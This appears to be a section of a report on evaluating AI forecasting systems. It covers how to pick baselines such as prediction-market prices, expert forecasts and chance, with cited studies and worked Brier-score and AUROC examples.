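A baseline's score is a poor guide to how much room is left for improvement. A student analysis, Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains*, found Brier scores of about 0.20 for prices on professional basketball and 0.02 for prices on elections. Although the basketball score is much worse, those prices may be nearly as good as anyone could make them.

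### Useful without an edge

A system can be worth using even if it never beats the best available forecast. Suppose a company makes many small decisions. An expert forecast costs $2,000 per decision and adds $50 of value compared with relying on the base rate, while an AI forecast costs $1 and adds $40. Only the AI forecast is worth paying for, even though the expert is more accurate.

This argument is weak where a market price exists, because anyone can read the price for free, but it is stronger for the many questions that nobody trades. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* names risk monitoring, such as whether one country will strike another by Friday, as the one area where what people bet on seems to match what readers want to know. The top bots nearly matched the professionals in the summer 2026 contest that Wilson describes, so a user without a market or a team of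 experts would lose little accuracy by relying on a bot for questions like those.

A simpler method is sometimes accurate enough. *Predicting replicability* compares prediction markets with simple surveys of researchers on whether 103 published findings would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. The markets correctly predicted 75 of the outcomes and the surveys 68. The reported test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.29), but it treated the two sets of answers as unrelated even though they covered the same findings. The result of a paired test would depend on how often the two methods disagreed. If they disagreed on nine findings and the markets were right on eight, the *p*-value would be about 0.04; if they disagreed on 21 and the markets were right on 14, it would be about 0.19.

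Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Alexander says prediction markets have been slow to offer these, partly because they must refund every bet if the condition isn't met, and partly because such questions attract fewer customers than sport. Several AI forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts, but in the year-old test mentioned earlier, AI systems did worse on these than on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute expects better measurements in a few months.

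Evaluators could test conditional forecasts without a market by comparing them with a simple rule that ignores the condition. If a crash has a 10% chance overall, the rule gives 10% under every condition. If a system can't beat this rule on the questions whose conditions came true, it has not shown that it understands the conditions.

Causal questions are even harder. A bad economy might help the Democrats win in 2026 and then continue into 2027, in which case a Democratic victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. The experts Alexander interviewed suggested adding detail to the conditions, such as the state of the economy before the election. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is impractical for people but possible for an AI, though expensive. At least one company does something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

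No market can pay out on a causal question, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to address this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times. They can then compare a causal forecast with the true effect, without needing an expert or a market as a baseline. But skill at predicting a game may not carry over to elections and economies.

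### Mispriced and thinly traded questions

A price can also be too weak a baseline. In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a study of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), reports that the forecasts were highly calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance, for example, happened about 30% of the time. But the researchers found systematic errors in some important areas. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the chances of events related to military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those related to elections.

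Errors like these can cancel out in the overall figures. Suppose a market prices every conflict question and every election question at 30%, and that 24% of the conflict events and 36% of the election events happen. If there are equal numbers of each, the market looks perfectly calibrated overall. A system that copied the price, then subtracted six points on conflict and added six on elections, would have a Brier score of 0.2064, compared with the market's 0.2100. It would have 1.7% less error than the market while needing to know only the topic of each question. An evaluator can avoid giving credit for this adjustment by correcting the price for each topic's past errors before using it as the baseline.

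The correction is itself a forecast and can be wrong. A million forecasts cover far fewer than a million independent events, because many contracts concern the same war or election. The direction of the error can depend on how broadly the evaluator defines a topic. The platforms overestimated technology events as a group, but Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. Lowering all technology forecasts to correct for the platforms' overestimates would have made that forecast worse. An AI system that matched the top forecasters on such questions would also have been badly wrong.

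A well-calibrated price isn't necessarily a hard baseline to beat. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out that a market giving every team a 50% chance in every game would be perfectly calibrated over a season but provide no information. A preprint of the million-forecast study, *The knowability of the future*, concluded from the calibration that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed", a broader claim than the published abstract makes. NEWSru.co.il reports that prices were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, and later became more accurate mainly because traders got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. An early price can therefore be well calibrated and still contain little more information than the base rate.

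The evidence is mixed on whether prices with little trading behind them deserve distrust. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compares two market designs. In a double auction, a trade happens only when a buyer and a seller agree on a price. In the other design, a formula sets the price, so traders can bet at any time, and each bet moves the price. The formula-based markets were more accurate, especially on questions with little activity, so the quality of a thinly traded price depends partly on the rules of the market.

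Decker, however, found no general tendency for markets with more money to be more accurate. People may bet more on questions that are harder to predict, which would hide a real benefit, so he looked for cases where money arrived by chance. When Polymarket traders win a bet, they tend to spend some of the winnings on the kinds of questions they usually trade. A surprise election result might therefore send extra money to New York weather markets because the winners often trade them. This extra money did not change prices or accuracy in the short run. Decker adds that the prospect of a large market could still encourage people to build better forecasts, which his method would not detect.

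Larger prediction markets are also not always more accurate. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes a study of 2,500 markets by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University, in which Polymarket was the least accurate platform and Kalshi the second least. PredictIt, a smaller site that long capped individual bets, was more accurate than both. An evaluator deciding whether a price is a strong baseline should therefore check the platform's past accuracy on similar questions rather than rely on the amount of money traded.

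### When chance is the right baseline

Chance is the right baseline when the question is whether a system has picked up any signal, and a market or an expert is too demanding. A new method for estimating pain from vital signs could do much worse than a nurse but better than chance, and that result could still be the first evidence that vital signs contain information about pain.

In the Manifold study, all 15 models had a Brier score above 0.25 on the main set, so always saying 50% would have beaten them all. A reader who saw only the comparison with the market, in which the models had about twice the error, could miss this and conclude that the models were half as good as the market.

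A bad Brier score may only reflect overconfidence, so the AUROC is a better test for signal. On the 94 newest questions, the average of the models' forecasts had an AUROC of 0.498, almost exactly the 0.5 expected from guessing. With so few questions, guessing would usually score between about 0.38 and 0.62, so a weak signal could have gone unnoticed.

Douven then trained two methods on older questions to give each model its own weight. On the 94 new questions they reached 0.633 and 0.657, just above that range. One of them, a logistic regression, gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so it lowered its forecast when those models raised theirs. The models' answers do seem to contain some information that a plain average hides. A comparison with the market price alone would not have shown that the average failed or that the weighted forecasts had modest success.

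Comparisons with chance can also expose leaks, as they did in the multiple-choice tests with the questions hidden. A stricter chance baseline may hold other factors fixed, as the random picks from the same sector did in Wang's trading study.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

A developer who says that a system "works" may mean that it can forecast, that it improves on what people do now, or that it can make money. Each claim needs its own baseline.

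| Claim | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| It has picked up some signal | Chance, calculated for the same questions and metric |
| It has forecasting ability | People, models or prices with the same information at the same date |
| It improves on current practice | What users do today, with all the tools and prices they can already see |
| It can make a profit | The price at which someone could have traded, after fees, and for shares a portfolio with the same exposures |

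For a claim about ability, the price shown to the model is usually a fairer baseline than the price on the due date if the model has no access to news. For a claim about current practice, the due-date price is fairer because a user can look it up. The system doesn't have to beat that price by itself if combining the two gives a user better forecasts than the price alone, as happened with *AIA Forecaster*.

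In an invented example, a model's training data ends in August, when the market gives an event a 40% chance. By December the market's estimate has risen to 80%. The model, with no news after August, forecasts 55%, and the event happens. The model's squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.36 for the August price and 0.04 for the December price. A trader who followed the model in December would have bet against the event at 20 cents a contract and lost the whole stake. If the same pattern held over hundreds of questions, the model would have shown real ability, because it did better than traders who had the same information. But its forecasts would still be less accurate than the December prices, which a user could look up.
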